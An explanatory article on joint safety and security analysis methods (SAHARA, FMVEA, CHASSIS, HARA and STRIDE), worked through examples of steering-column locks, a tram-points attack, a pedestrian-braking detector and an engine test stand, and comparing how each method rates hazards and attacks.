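# SAHARA, FMVEA and CHASSIS: combined safety and security analysis for machine-learning systems

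## Hazards, threats and learned components

SAHARA, FMVEA and CHASSIS are three methods for jointly analysing the safety and security of technical systems. Safety engineers try to prevent a system from injuring people by accident, while security engineers try to prevent attackers from harming it or using it to cause harm. CHASSIS (2012) describes accidents and attacks as misuse cases, FMVEA (2014) puts failures and attacks in one table, and SAHARA (2015) rates security threats alongside vehicle hazards. Each method extends a technique that engineers already used, and is hard to understand without knowing that technique. Many of the systems analysed now contain components that learned their behaviour from data, which fail in their own ways and give attackers new ways to attack.

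Engineers call the joint analysis of safety and security co-analysis. The two were usually analyzed separately. *Safety and Security Co-Analyses*, a review by Lisova, Šljivo and Čaušević of papers from 2012 to 2017, explains that malfunctions were the main worry in safety-critical systems until those systems went online. A brake controller connected to an outside network, for example, is not safe unless it is also secure.

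Safety and security analysts use different terms for what can go wrong. In safety analysis, a hazard is a system state that can lead to an accident. For example, a car whose steering has locked at speed is in a hazardous state even if it stops without hitting anything. In security analysis, a threat is a potential cause of deliberate harm to a system or, through it, to people, and a vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can exploit.

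### An attack that caused an accident

In January 2008 the press reported that a 14-year-old in the Polish city of Łódź had turned a television remote control into a device that moved the points on the city's tram tracks. According to iTnews' *Teenager hacks Polish tram system*, one driver tried to turn right but the tram veered left, and its rear wagon jumped the tracks and hit a passing tram. Another derailment injured twelve passengers. The number of derailments is uncertain. A police spokesman spoke of four, but according to the police statement in Dark Reading's *Teenage Hacker Takes Over Polish Tram System* (2008), the boy admitted to switching the points three times and causing one derailment.

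The blog post *Hacking Trains* (2008) suggests a likely mechanism: tram drivers normally set the points themselves with an infrared signal, and the boy worked out the code. If so, the vulnerability was a receiver that accepted commands from anyone with the right transmitter, and the threat was an outsider who built one. The hazard was a set of points in the wrong position for the approaching tram, which a corroded relay could also have caused. A safety engineer who considered only corroded relays would have listed the hazard but missed one of its causes.

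### How safety engineers look for hazards

Carmakers start with hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), which the automotive safety standard ISO 26262 requires. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (Schildbach, 2018) explains the procedure from the standard's first edition. Engineers describe a function of the vehicle without specifying its hardware or software, and list the ways the function could malfunction. They then consider each malfunction in different driving situations. If the combination could hurt someone, they record it as a hazardous event and give it three ratings.

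| Rating | What it measures | Lowest grade | Highest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity (S) | How bad the injuries could be | S0: no injuries | S3: life-threatening or fatal injuries |
| Exposure (E) | How often the vehicle is in that situation | E0: almost never | E4: very frequently |
| Controllability (C) | Whether an average driver could avoid the harm | C0: controllable in general | C3: difficult or impossible to control |

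The three grades together determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, which sets how rigorous the later safety work must be. Schildbach finds the level by adding the three numbers. A sum of 10 means ASIL D, the strictest level; 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Any event with a lower sum, or with a zero among its grades, falls under "quality management" (QM), which means ordinary engineering practice with no special safety measures. For example, if a team rates a steering column that locks on the motorway as S3, E4 and C3, the sum is 10 and the event gets ASIL D. If drivers could normally cope, the C3 would become C2 and the level would drop to ASIL C.

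*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) lists some typical ASIL ratings. Inadvertent airbag deployment and some kinds of unwanted braking are rated D, brake-light outages B, and failure of the rear lights on both sides A. For every hazardous event rated above QM, engineers write a safety goal such as "prevent the steering from locking while the car moves". *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) describes how all later safety requirements derive from these goals.

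Looking up the ASIL is mechanical, but assigning the grades takes judgement. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, collected 3,000 HARA cases from industrial projects and had two functional-safety engineers review each one. The reviewers agreed on about 90% of the annotations, and a senior engineer settled the rest. That is good agreement for expert judgement, but a difference of one grade on one scale can change an event's ASIL. The team also gave the cases to nine large language models, which often described the hazards plausibly but did badly at the ratings, with controllability a major source of error.

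HARA depends on someone having thought of the malfunction. Guide words, which come from the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), can help. They are prompts such as "no", "more" or "late", and engineers apply each one in turn to an element of the design to see what deviation it suggests. *Standard Compliant Hazard and Threat Analysis for the Automotive Domain* uses the example of an electronic steering-column lock, which should hold the wheel when the driver immobilises the car and release it when the driver wants to drive. Two of the resulting faults are "no lock" and "unintended lock". With the car parked, "no lock" leads to theft, which ISO 26262 does not cover because it deals with injury to people and not with loss of property. "Unintended lock" on the road leads to loss of steering control, which the standard does cover.

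Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works from the parts upwards. For each part, engineers write down how it can fail (the failure mode), why (the cause) and what the failure does to the rest of the system (the effect). In the steering lock, the cause might be a worn spring, the failure mode a bolt that locks without a command, and the effect a driver who cannot steer. Engineers record the failures in a long table, one per row. FMEA covers single parts thoroughly, but it can miss two faults that are harmless separately and dangerous together. Schildbach names FMEA as one way of finding the malfunctions that go into a HARA, so one technique often supplies input for the other.

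### How security engineers look for threats

STRIDE is Microsoft's list of six threat types, named for their initials. The definitions below follow Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*. The last column lists the property that each threat breaks and comes from *Threat Modeling* by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues.

| Threat | Meaning | Property it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Claiming a false identity | Authentication |
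| Tampering | Changing data without permission | Integrity |
| Repudiation | Doing something and then denying it | Non-repudiation |
| Information disclosure | Leaking sensitive data | Confidentiality |
| Denial of service | Crashing or overloading a system | Availability |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining rights one should not have | Authorisation |

Analysts draw the system as a diagram of data flows and examine each element in turn. A running program can suffer all six threats. Data in storage or in transit is subject to tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, while the people and outside systems at the edges are subject to spoofing and repudiation. Like HAZOP, the procedure applies a fixed list of prompts throughout the system, so the outcome depends less on what the analysts happen to remember. Hernan and colleagues caution that even if every component resists spoofing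 by itself, nobody can yet show that the assembled system does, and that threats often appear only when systems join into larger ones.

For example, *Standard Compliant Hazard and Threat Analysis for the Automotive Domain* lists five threats to the steering lock. In one, a device plugged into the car's diagnostic socket sends an "engine off" message, which the car's gateway passes on to the lock. In another, a malicious audio file takes over the entertainment unit and resets the lock, whose default state is locked. All five lead to loss of steering control, which the safety analysis had already identified as a hazard that a fault could cause.

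Software designers also use a less formal technique, the misuse case. A use case describes, step by step, how someone uses a system for its intended purpose. For example, a tram driver approaches a junction and sends a signal, and the points move. A misuse case describes how someone or something could cause harm by using the system or interfering with it, such as a bystander sending the same signal just before the tram arrives. Microsoft similarly recommends that its designers shift from considering how a product should work to considering how people might abuse it. Misuse cases need no special notation, and people who are neither safety nor security specialists can read and challenge them, but they cover only the harms their writers thought of.

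### Parts that learn from data

A learned component gets its behaviour from training on data, not from rules written by a programmer. To build a pedestrian detector, for example, people draw a box around every pedestrian in a set of images. A training algorithm then repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until the network's boxes match the human ones, so the finished program has no line of code that defines a pedestrian.

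A detector that overlooks a pedestrian at dusk may contain no broken part and no programming mistake. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) treats the training data as the specification of a learned component, which is incomplete because nobody can collect an example of every possible input. Gaps in the data, rare cases, badly drawn bounding boxes and accidental patterns all lead to errors. For example, one system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background. The report concludes that perception systems built this way will never be perfect and that designers must plan around their errors.

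Attackers can exploit the same dependence on data. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input so that a trained model produces a wrong output. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology published by the US standards institute NIST, calls the altered input an adversarial example. It often looks unchanged to a human, and well-known cases include stop signs that a model classified as speed-limit signs. The attacker does not need access to the computer. The National Academies note that stickers on real objects have fooled vision systems.

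In a poisoning attack, someone manipulates the training data so that the trained model behaves wrongly. The model may fail in general, or only when a chosen trigger appears, such as a small square of white pixels. Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal a failure that depends on a trigger. Vassilev and colleagues also count direct tampering with the model's parameters as poisoning.

### A pedestrian detector that can brake the car

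Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) built SMIRK, a system that brakes a car automatically to avoid hitting pedestrians. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, they published its complete safety case, the structured argument that its learned component is safe enough. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, on a rural road in clear daylight, at no more than 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. When the radar detects an object less than four seconds from collision, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second learned component rejects images unlike those in the training data. If the network finds a pedestrian and the second component accepts the image, the car brakes at full force.

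A simplified version makes a convenient example. It drops the radar and the second learned component, and it has an update channel, as a car on the road would need. The car is an illustration and not a published design. It has five parts:

- The camera looks ahead through the windscreen and sends images to the detector.
- The trained detector is a neural network that reports whether an image shows a pedestrian, and where.
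- The braking logic is conventional software. It judges whether a collision is imminent and commands the emergency brake.
- The update channel carries new versions of the detector from the manufacturer to cars that customers already own.
- The training pipeline stays at the manufacturer. It runs from collecting and labelling images through training and testing to release.

The car's two hazards are failing to brake for a pedestrian and braking without cause. Borg and colleagues identified the same two in their own HARA workshop and called them "missed pedestrian" and "ghost braking". They judged a missed pedestrian the more severe, with a high risk of death, but easy to control (a low C grade on the ISO scale) because the driver can still brake. Ghost braking can also kill, and they judged that the driver would have no chance to counteract it. Setting the detector to report a pedestrian on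 weaker evidence reduces missed pedestrians but increases ghost braking.

Their requirements allow for some error in such a design. The detector may miss up to 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres and raise a false alarm in up to 0.1% of images within 80 metres. The training set was also narrow, as it came entirely from the simulator and showed three human figures. The child and the construction worker appeared only in the final verification data.

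### What two separate analyses can miss

None of that work considers an attacker, and Borg and colleagues say so. They followed ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a malfunction and excludes deliberate attacks. ISO 26262, as Schildbach describes it, covers malfunctions and also leaves out security. A separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434, covers attacks on vehicles. This division works as long as each team knows what information the other needs.

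Security measures can conflict with safety requirements. *Rapid Integration of CPS Security and Safety* (Asplund, McDermid and colleagues, 2018) describes a ship on which anyone could switch the engines into a mode that improved efficiency for a while but wore them out in the long run. The security engineers proposed a password, with a lockout after repeated wrong attempts. The safety engineers pointed out that the crew might need that mode in an emergency, when people mistype passwords. Both sides settled for a lock on the door of the room, which meant giving up any record of who had used the function. Lisova and colleagues give a simpler example, in which encryption protects a message but also delays it, possibly until it is too late to be useful for safety.

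It is harder to say how common such collisions are. In one project that Asplund and colleagues call run-of-the-mill, 16% of the requirements concerned security, and 5% of those (0.8% of all requirements) had unexpected interactions with safety. They calculate a cost saving of 20% from catching these early, but the figure is better read as a maximum, because it appears to assume that every late repair costs 25 times the original work, which is their upper bound.

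There is also a reasonable case for keeping safety and security analysis separate. Asplund and colleagues cite the objection that merging them can compromise the techniques of both, and note the cost of training engineers outside their own field. They prefer quick exchanges between two expert teams to one merged method. But they also observe that expertise in computer security does not bring an understanding of how an attack affects the physical world, and exchanges only help if someone recognises what the other team needs to know.

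Separating safety analysis from security analysis does the most damage when teams estimate probability. Safety engineers may reasonably set aside an event that is improbable enough, and HARA builds this in through the exposure rating. Hernan and colleagues point out that this reasoning fails when someone is trying to cause the event. A flaw with a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing at random will appear whenever an attacker arranges the conditions for it. For a learned component, a picture can create those conditions. For example, a printed pattern stuck beside a crossing could make the detector overlook a person standing there, so the car does not brake, even though the camera works, the braking logic runs as written, and no intruder has touched the car's network. A safety team that considers only chance errors will dismiss the pattern as too unlikely, if it thinks of it at all, and a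 security team that checks only messages, logins and stored data will find nothing wrong with them.

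## SAHARA: rating security threats alongside vehicle hazards

SAHARA, short for Security-Aware Hazard and Risk Analysis, extends the hazard analysis of cars to consider how much skill and equipment an attack would take. Nobody could have estimated the odds that a 14-year-old in Łódź would want to move the tram points, but an engineer who knew the signalling could have judged the skill and equipment needed. *SAHARA* (Macher, Sporer and colleagues, 2015) presented the method, which came from Graz University of Technology and the engineering company AVL List. The method starts from HARA and adds a STRIDE search for threats and a scale for rating them.

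An unrelated method, also called SAHARA, is a systematic way of doing ordinary automotive hazard analysis. Kemmann and Trapp proposed it in *SAHARA*, and it became the subject of Kemmann's doctoral dissertation, also titled *SAHARA* (Kemmann, 2015). Kemmann defended the dissertation in February 2015, a few weeks before the Graz team presented its own SAHARA at a conference, so a reference from those years that gives only the name "SAHARA" could mean either method.

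### The five steps

Chockalingam, Hadžiosmanović and colleagues (2017), in *Integrated Safety and Security Risk Assessment Methods*, surveyed seven methods of co-analysis and broke SAHARA into five steps:

1. Engineers carry out an ordinary HARA. They give each hazard an ASIL and write down a safety goal and a safe state, meaning a condition in which the vehicle poses no danger.
2. They search the system for threats with STRIDE.
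3. They rate each threat for the resources an attacker would need (R), the know-how an attacker would need (K) and the criticality of the threat (T).
4. They combine the three ratings into a security level, or SecL.
5. They pass every threat that may violate a safety goal to the safety analysis. The condition for passing it on is a T above 2, and since the scale ends at 3, that means T = 3.

Chockalingam and colleagues call SAHARA a sequential method because the safety assessment comes before the security assessment. This order is useful because the team already has the safety goals when it rates a threat and can check the threat against them.

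### R, K, T and the security level

The level descriptions below come from Macher, Armengaud and colleagues (2016), *A Review of Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment Methods*, as given in *STRIDE-Based Cybersecurity Threat Modeling, Risk Assessment and Treatment* (2024), which applies SAHARA to a car's infotainment system. They are examples, not strict definitions.

| Level | Know-how (K) | Resources (R) | Threat criticality (T) |
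|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No previous knowledge | No tools | No impact |
| 1 | Basic knowledge of the system | Standard tools, such as a screwdriver | Partial disruption of a service |
| 2 | Proficient knowledge of the internals, with a focused interest | Simple tools, such as a sniffer or an oscilloscope | Significant damage; manipulated invoices; harm to privacy |
| 3 | (no such level) | Advanced tools, such as a bus simulator or a flasher | High security impact possible |

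A sniffer records the messages on a car's internal network, called a bus. A bus simulator can produce such messages, and a flasher overwrites the software in a control unit.

The same study reproduces the SecL table from the 2015 paper:

| R | K | T = 0 | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
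| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Higher grades for R and K lower the SecL because they mean a harder attack. The formula SecL = T + 2 − R − K, limited to the range 0 to 4, matches the table with two exceptions. A threat with no impact (T = 0) always gets 0, however easy the attack is. When T = 3 and the attack needs the best tools and the most knowledge, the formula gives 0 but the table gives 1, so no threat with T = 3 gets SecL 0.

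Because SAHARA adds R and K, a point for tools counts the same as a point for knowledge. An attack that takes a screwdriver and proficient knowledge (R = 1, K = 2) gets the same SecL as one that takes a bus simulator and no knowledge (R = 3, K = 0). It is unclear whether the two attacks are equally likely. Macher and colleagues describe their scheme as a way to classify the probability of threats, but R and K measure the difficulty of an attack and don't account for motive.

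### From a threat to a safety goal

The electronic steering-column lock shows how these steps work together. The ratings here are illustrative, not published values. Suppose the HARA has rated "steering locks on the motorway" ASIL D, with the safety goal "prevent the steering from locking while the car moves". The STRIDE search then finds the diagnostic-socket device that sends a false "engine off" message. Building it requires good knowledge of the car's internal messages (K = 2) and equipment that can imitate them (R = 3). Locked steering at speed can kill, so T = 3. The table gives SecL 1 for these ratings.

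Because T = 3, the threat goes to the safety team, who attach it to their existing safety goal. The false message and the worn spring are now both treated as causes of the same hazard. SAHARA merges the list of hazards and the list of threats at the safety goal.

Now suppose somebody starts selling the finished device online. A buyer needs no knowledge (K = 0), and the team might reasonably count a cheap gadget as a standard tool (R = 1). The SecL rises from 1 to 4. The ASIL is still D because locked steering is as dangerous as before.

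ASIL and SecL are separate scales, although each has five steps. Cioroaica, Kar and Sorokos write in *Comparison of Safety and Security analysis techniques* that SAHARA aligns the SecL to the ASIL, but an ASIL comes from severity, exposure and controllability, none of which appears in the SecL table. The SecL also doesn't determine which threats go to the safety team. The plug-in device went to that team at SecL 1, while a privacy breach that needs no tools and no knowledge (R = 0, K = 0, T = 2) has SecL 4 and stays with the security team.

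Some threats with T = 3 will match no existing safety goal. They point to a hazard missing from the HARA, which the safety team then has to rate like any other. The exposure grade needs care because an attacker can wait for the right situation.

### What two applications found

The Graz team tried SAHARA on a battery management system, the electronics that control the battery pack of an electric or hybrid car. According to *STRIDE-Based Cybersecurity Threat Modeling, Risk Assessment and Treatment*, SAHARA identified 34% more hazardous situations than a traditional HARA did. This is encouraging but not very surprising, because a traditional HARA doesn't cover attacks. The result also comes from a single system analysed by the method's inventors, and it doesn't measure how serious the additional situations were.

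The infotainment study shows more clearly how the ratings behave because it lists all of them. The team diagrammed the onboard computer and its connections to Wi-Fi, the mobile network, Bluetooth, NFC short-range radio and the car's internal bus. Microsoft's STRIDE tool then generated a list of 34 threats. The team rated the first, in which an attacker impersonates a process on the onboard computer, K = 2, R = 2 and T = 3, for a SecL of 1. In another, the attacker alters data from the NFC reader, for instance so that a door won't unlock. This attack needs only standard tools (R = 1) and gets a SecL of 2.

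Of the 34 threats, 28 were rated SecL 1, four SecL 2 and two SecL 0. With four-fifths of the threats on one level, the scale is not much help in deciding which to deal with first. The team sorted the threats into 29 of high priority and five of low priority, but in practice T alone determined priority, since the 29 are exactly the threats with T = 3. Of the 28 threats at SecL 1, 25 count as high priority and three as low.

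The transfer rule relies heavily on one rating, which the team didn't apply consistently. It gave T = 3 to an attacker who reads call logs and messages over Bluetooth, although the table of levels places harm to privacy at 2. Under the rule, stolen call logs would then go to a safety analysis that deals only with injury. The wording of the scale makes this mistake easy, because its example for level 3, "high security impact possible", doesn't mention injury. For the transfer to work, a team should probably ask separately whether each threat could violate a safety goal and, if so, which one.

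### Where the threats come from

Cioroaica and colleagues applied SAHARA and three other methods to a convoy of cars that receives speed limits by radio. They praised SAHARA's rating mechanism, but it was the only method of the four in which they found no clear direction for the analysis itself. An analyst can use the SecL table to grade a threat but may not know where to look for threats in the system.

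The same paper gives a partial reply, noting that the STRIDE categories work as guide words. The infotainment team went through its data-flow diagram element by element, which is a good search procedure, but somebody still has to decide what belongs in the diagram and which parts to examine. The team left out the USB port because an attacker would have to plug something in physically. The same reasoning would have ruled out the diagnostic-socket attack on the steering lock.

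Dobaj, Ekert and colleagues (2021), including Macher, gave a fuller answer in *Cybersecurity Threat Analysis, Risk Assessment and Design Patterns*. They describe the steps that come before rating threats, using an electric power-steering unit as their case. Engineers first define the unit and its interfaces, then analyse its critical functions and the hardware and software it relies on. From this they list the assets, the things that need protection, and draw a threat model to catch any they have missed. They then use STRIDE to identify threats to each asset, such as tampering with the steering-angle request that the driver-assistance computer sends over the bus, and write a concrete scenario for each threat that applies. These steps don't depend on a particular rating scheme, so a SAHARA team could use them unchanged.

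It doesn't fully solve the problem of multi-stage attacks, which *STRIDE-Based Cybersecurity Threat Modeling, Risk Assessment and Treatment* lists as SAHARA's main weakness. In a real attack described by Dobaj and colleagues, the attackers first recorded bus messages from a car of the same model and learned their format. They then broke through the firewall of the target car's internet gateway. Finally, they sent false messages reporting a speed below 5 km/h, so that the steering unit accepted commands from the parking assistant while the car was moving fast.

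The recording step harms nobody by itself, so it would never reach the safety team if it were rated alone. The last step clearly has T = 3, but its R and K don't account for the resources and know-how needed to get through the gateway. An analyst has to rate the whole chain as a single threat, and SAHARA has no step for combining steps into a chain.

### What a security level commits anyone to

Engineers can look up which measures ISO 26262 recommends for each ASIL. Rosenstatter and Olovsson's *Open Problems when Mapping Automotive Security Levels to System Requirements* gives the example of independent parallel redundancy, in which separate channels do the same job so that the system still works if one fails. The standard recommends it for software at ASIL C and highly recommends it at ASIL D.

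Nothing comparable exists for the SecL. Macher and colleagues intended it to help determine the appropriate number of countermeasures, but as Rosenstatter and Olovsson point out, they gave no method for deriving system requirements from it. *strideSEA* (2025), which proposes a rival approach, also objects that SAHARA does not lead to any recommended security controls. A team that rates a threat at SecL 3 knows that it deserves more attention than one at SecL 1, but must still work out whether to encrypt the message, authenticate the sender or remove the socket.

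This gap may be partly due to timing, because SAHARA belongs to the concept phase, when much of the hardware and software is undecided and a detailed list of controls would be premature. Rosenstatter and Olovsson find the same gap in two better-known automotive schemes, EVITA and HEAVENS.

### DREAD and attacks on many cars

The SecL table does not account for the number of vehicles affected. That hardly matters for a worn spring, but Rosenstatter and Olovsson note that an attacker who finds a way into one car can often use it on every car of that model. The attacker may not need to be near the cars if the attack is carried out over the internet.

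In 2016 Macher and colleagues used DREAD, another rating scheme. Its five criteria are damage, reproducibility (how easily the attack can be repeated), exploitability (how little effort it takes), affected users and discoverability (how easily someone could find the weakness). *STRIDE-Based Cybersecurity Threat Modeling, Risk Assessment and Treatment* scores each criterion from 1 to 3 and adds the scores. A total of 12 to 15 means high risk, 8 to 11 medium and 5 to 7 low.

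Accounts of the 2016 proposal differ. Cioroaica and colleagues report it as a recommendation to use DREAD instead of STRIDE for distributed systems. *strideSEA* describes it as an extension of SAHARA that ranks threats by risk. The second account makes more sense, because STRIDE is a list for finding threats and DREAD is a scale for grading them. DREAD could replace R, K and T, but a team would still need STRIDE to find the threats.

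The infotainment study rated its 34 threats with both SAHARA and DREAD. DREAD put 31 of them at high risk and three at medium, so it separated them no better than SAHARA did. The two schemes disagreed most about two denial-of-service attacks, one through NFC and one on Bluetooth, which SAHARA rated low priority and DREAD rated high. This comparison is weak evidence because the DREAD scale printed in the study gives the most points to attacks that are hardest to reproduce, exploit and discover, when a risk scale should give them the fewest. The case for DREAD rests instead on its criterion of affected users, which SAHARA lacks.

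### SAHARA and ISO/SAE 21434

When Macher and colleagues published SAHARA, the car industry had no security standard comparable to ISO 26262. ISO/SAE 21434 followed in August 2021 and included its own procedure for threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023) describes TARA's six activities.

Engineers first identify assets and the damage that compromising them would cause. For brake messages, the damage might be a collision after unintended full braking. They then identify threat scenarios, such as someone forging those messages. Next they rate the impact on road users as severe, major, moderate or negligible, separately for safety, money, operation and privacy. They work out the attack paths that could lead to the threat and rate each path's feasibility from very low to high. Finally, they combine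 impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5.

SAHARA covers much of the same ground with fewer ratings:

| ISO/SAE 21434 | Nearest equivalent in SAHARA |
|---|---|
| Impact, in four separate categories | T, a single scale |
| Attack feasibility, for example from time, expertise, knowledge of the item, opportunity and equipment | R and K |
| Attack path analysis | None |
| Risk value, 1 to 5 | SecL, 0 to 4 |

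The standard leaves the details of the ratings open. It doesn't define exactly what the grades mean, and a company may use its own formula or table for the risk value. Dobaj and colleagues conclude that a team may use SAHARA or HEAVENS to fill the gap. For their own steering unit they chose HEAVENS, even though SAHARA's lead author was on the team. They don't explain the choice, but HEAVENS rates safety, financial, operational and privacy or legal impact separately, much as the standard requires, and a SAHARA team would have to split T into four to do the same. (HEAVENS also calls its result a "security level" and abbreviates it SecL, so a SecL in an automotive report is not necessarily SAHARA's.)

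STRIDE carries over more easily. *Technical Report* (2022), which describes a way to automate threat analysis for vehicles, notes that ISO/SAE 21434 also recommends STRIDE.

Under ISO/SAE 21434, the security team takes its safety impact rating from ISO 26262, so knowledge about injuries passes from safety to security. Information moves the other way in SAHARA's last step, where the security team gives the safety team causes of harm that a HARA would not have covered. A carmaker that follows ISO/SAE 21434 can add this step with little extra work. The TARA has already identified the threats with a severe safety impact, so someone only has to check each one against the list of safety goals.

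## FMVEA: failures and attacks in one table

FMVEA (Failure Mode, Vulnerabilities and Effects Analysis) puts failures and attacks in one table from the start, whereas SAHARA keeps separate lists of hazards and threats. Chockalingam and colleagues call FMVEA non-sequential because the team can add entries in any order. The team goes through the system part by part, as in FMEA, so it always knows which part to examine next.

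Schmittner, Gruber and colleagues introduced the method in 2014 in *Security Application of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*. They reasoned that an attack follows much the same steps as a failure, so engineers who know FMEA can describe both on the same form.

### An attack described like a failure

FMEA follows a failure from its cause through the failure mode to the effect. The security version needs one more element. A worn spring will eventually give way without anyone's help, but a vulnerability does nothing until somebody exploits it. Schmittner and colleagues call that somebody the threat agent, and its closest counterpart in safety is the random event that makes a part fail. The electronic steering-column lock can illustrate both chains:

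| Failure | Steering-lock example | Attack | Steering-lock example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure cause | A worn spring | Vulnerability | The lock obeys an "engine off" message without checking the sender |
| Random event | The spring gives way | Threat agent | Someone who plugs a device into the diagnostic socket |
| Failure mode | The bolt locks without a command | Threat mode | Spoofing: the device poses as part of the car |
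| Failure effect | The driver cannot steer | Threat effect | The driver cannot steer |

Threat modes come from STRIDE, so each one corresponds to a security property that the attacker has broken, such as authenticity or integrity. The threat effect is the damage to the system's reliability, availability, maintainability or safety. No fixed rule links a threat mode to its effect, so analysts have to work out the effect for each system. Spoofing, for example, might spoil a batch of measurements in one factory and wreck a machine in another.

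Schmittner and colleagues sort vulnerabilities into hardware, software and network, using categories from a security standard. A hardware vulnerability might be a microcontroller that anyone can reprogram because someone skipped a step when commissioning it. Their threat agents are hackers, computer criminals, terrorists, industrial spies and insiders, each with typical aims and resources.

### From functions to rows

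The 2014 paper applies FMVEA to an engine test stand in an industrial plant. A measurement device takes readings from the engine, and workers read the results and change the settings at a local control panel. The device also records its own condition, and a remote maintenance system, the "backend", can query that record over GSM, the mobile phone network.

The first step is a functional analysis. The team wrote down the purpose of the whole system, "dependable measurements of different systems", and broke it into 13 functions. It assigned nine to the measurement device, three to the control panel and one to the backend. It then marked which devices need to communicate. The measurement device connects to both the control panel and the backend, which do not connect to each other.

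From there, the team takes one component at a time and does the following:

1. It lists the component's failure modes and threat modes.
2. It works out the effect of each mode on the system and grades how severe that effect is.
3. It looks for causes: faults for a failure mode, vulnerabilities and threat agents for a threat mode.
4. It estimates how probable the failure or attack is, and moves on to the next mode or component.

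In FMVEA, analysts consider effects before causes, which is useful for security. A team can establish that impersonating the measurement device would be dangerous before anyone knows how to do it, and then look for the vulnerabilities that would make it possible.

The number of rows grows quickly. Spoofing the measurement device is one threat mode on one component, but it produced four rows because the attacker could use the false identity to do four different things. Each row also records what the system was doing at the time. For example, stealing the backend's login details only works while the backend is logging in.

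### Scoring the attacker and the target

FMVEA rates an attack on four factors, each from 1 to 3. Two describe the attacker and two describe the system.

| Factor | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | The system is a target of opportunity | The attacker is mildly interested | The system is the main target |
| Capabilities | Low | Medium | High |
| Reachability | No network connection | Private network | Public network |
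| Unusualness | Restricted components | Commercially available components | Standard components |

"Capabilities" covers money, knowledge and other resources. "Unusualness" is a confusing name because the most ordinary systems get the highest grade. The scale itself is reasonable, since attackers know less about rare equipment and need more effort to find its flaws.

The score is a simple sum:

attack probability = motivation + capabilities + reachability + unusualness

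FMVEA's attack probability is a score from 4 to 12. It is not an actual probability, and a score of 8 does not mean an attack is twice as likely as one with a score of 4. Schmittner and colleagues calculate the score by adding up its factors, an idea they took from DREAD.

Unlike SAHARA, FMVEA includes the attacker's motivation. A disgruntled employee and a bored teenager may have the same tools and knowledge but very different reasons to attack a particular factory. This adds work, because the team has to score every attack separately for each kind of attacker. Schmittner and colleagues used two kinds, a determined insider with little hacking skill (motivation 3, capabilities 1) and a more skilled hacker with no special interest in the test stand (motivation 1, capabilities 2).

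### Four attacks on the test stand

In all four published rows, an attacker pretends to be the measurement device:

| Row | What the attacker does | Connection | Severity | Insider | Hacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sends false measurements | Internal | Critical | 8 | 7 |
| 2 | Sends false data on the device's condition | GSM | Marginal | 9 | 8 |
| 3 | Steals login details | GSM | Insignificant | 9 | 8 |
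| 4 | Intercepts changes to the configuration | Internal | Catastrophic | 8 | 7 |

In row 4, an insider intercepts the new settings that workers send from the control panel and replies that the device has accepted them. The internal connection is a private network (2) built from commercially available components (2), which gives the system 4 points. The insider adds 4, for a total of 8. The stand can tilt an engine to test its lubrication in curves. If one measurement device is running a different test cycle at that moment, the engine and the stand could both be destroyed, so the severity is catastrophic.

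In row 2 the insider sets up a fake base station, so the GSM traffic between the measurement device and the backend passes through the insider's equipment. A wireless link counts as a public network (3) and its components are also commercially available (2), so the system gets 5 points and the total is 9. The false data could make the device look worn out and trigger unnecessary maintenance. Production stops for a while, but the products are unaffected, so the severity is marginal.

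The second of these attacks is rated more likely, but it is less important. Its likelihood is one point higher on a nine-value scale, while its severity is two grades lower because it would cause a stoppage rather than wreck the test stand. A factory that could implement only one countermeasure should protect the internal connection.

The marginal grade in row 2 is questionable, though. Schmittner and colleagues justify it only by the cost of early maintenance, but they note that an attacker could also make the device look healthier than it is, so that a defect goes undetected. An undetected defect might lead to false measurements, which they rate critical in row 1. It would be safer to split row 2 and grade the two cases separately.

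The paper's text also assigns rows 1 and 2 to the GSM connection and rows 3 and 4 to the internal one, but in the table the GSM rows are 2 and 3. The table is almost certainly right, because the false measurements in row 1 go to the control panel, which has no GSM link, and the login details in row 3 belong to the backend, whose only link is GSM.

A more serious problem is that the four factors are simply added, so they cannot affect one another. Running a fake base station takes skill, and the insider has little, yet the insider scores 9 for this attack and the more skilled hacker only 8, because the insider's high motivation makes up for the low skill. Attacking the internal connection requires physical access, which insiders have and most hackers don't. The hacker still scores 7, one point below the insider, because reachability is rated for the system and is the same for every attacker.

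### Why the scores of failures and attacks don't compare

All four published rows are attacks. A row for a failure would look much the same except in the probability column. Suppose a sensor in the measurement device drifts out of adjustment about once in ten years. The effect, false measurements, and the severity are the same as in row 1. But the failure's likelihood is a rate and the insider attack's is a score of 8, and the method has no way to determine which is more likely.

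Schmittner and colleagues acknowledge that they have not calibrated the attack scores against failure probabilities. This is a large gap, because FMVEA is meant to treat failures and attacks together. The common table is valuable for showing that a fault and an attack can have the same effect, but it can't yet be used to rank the two by risk.

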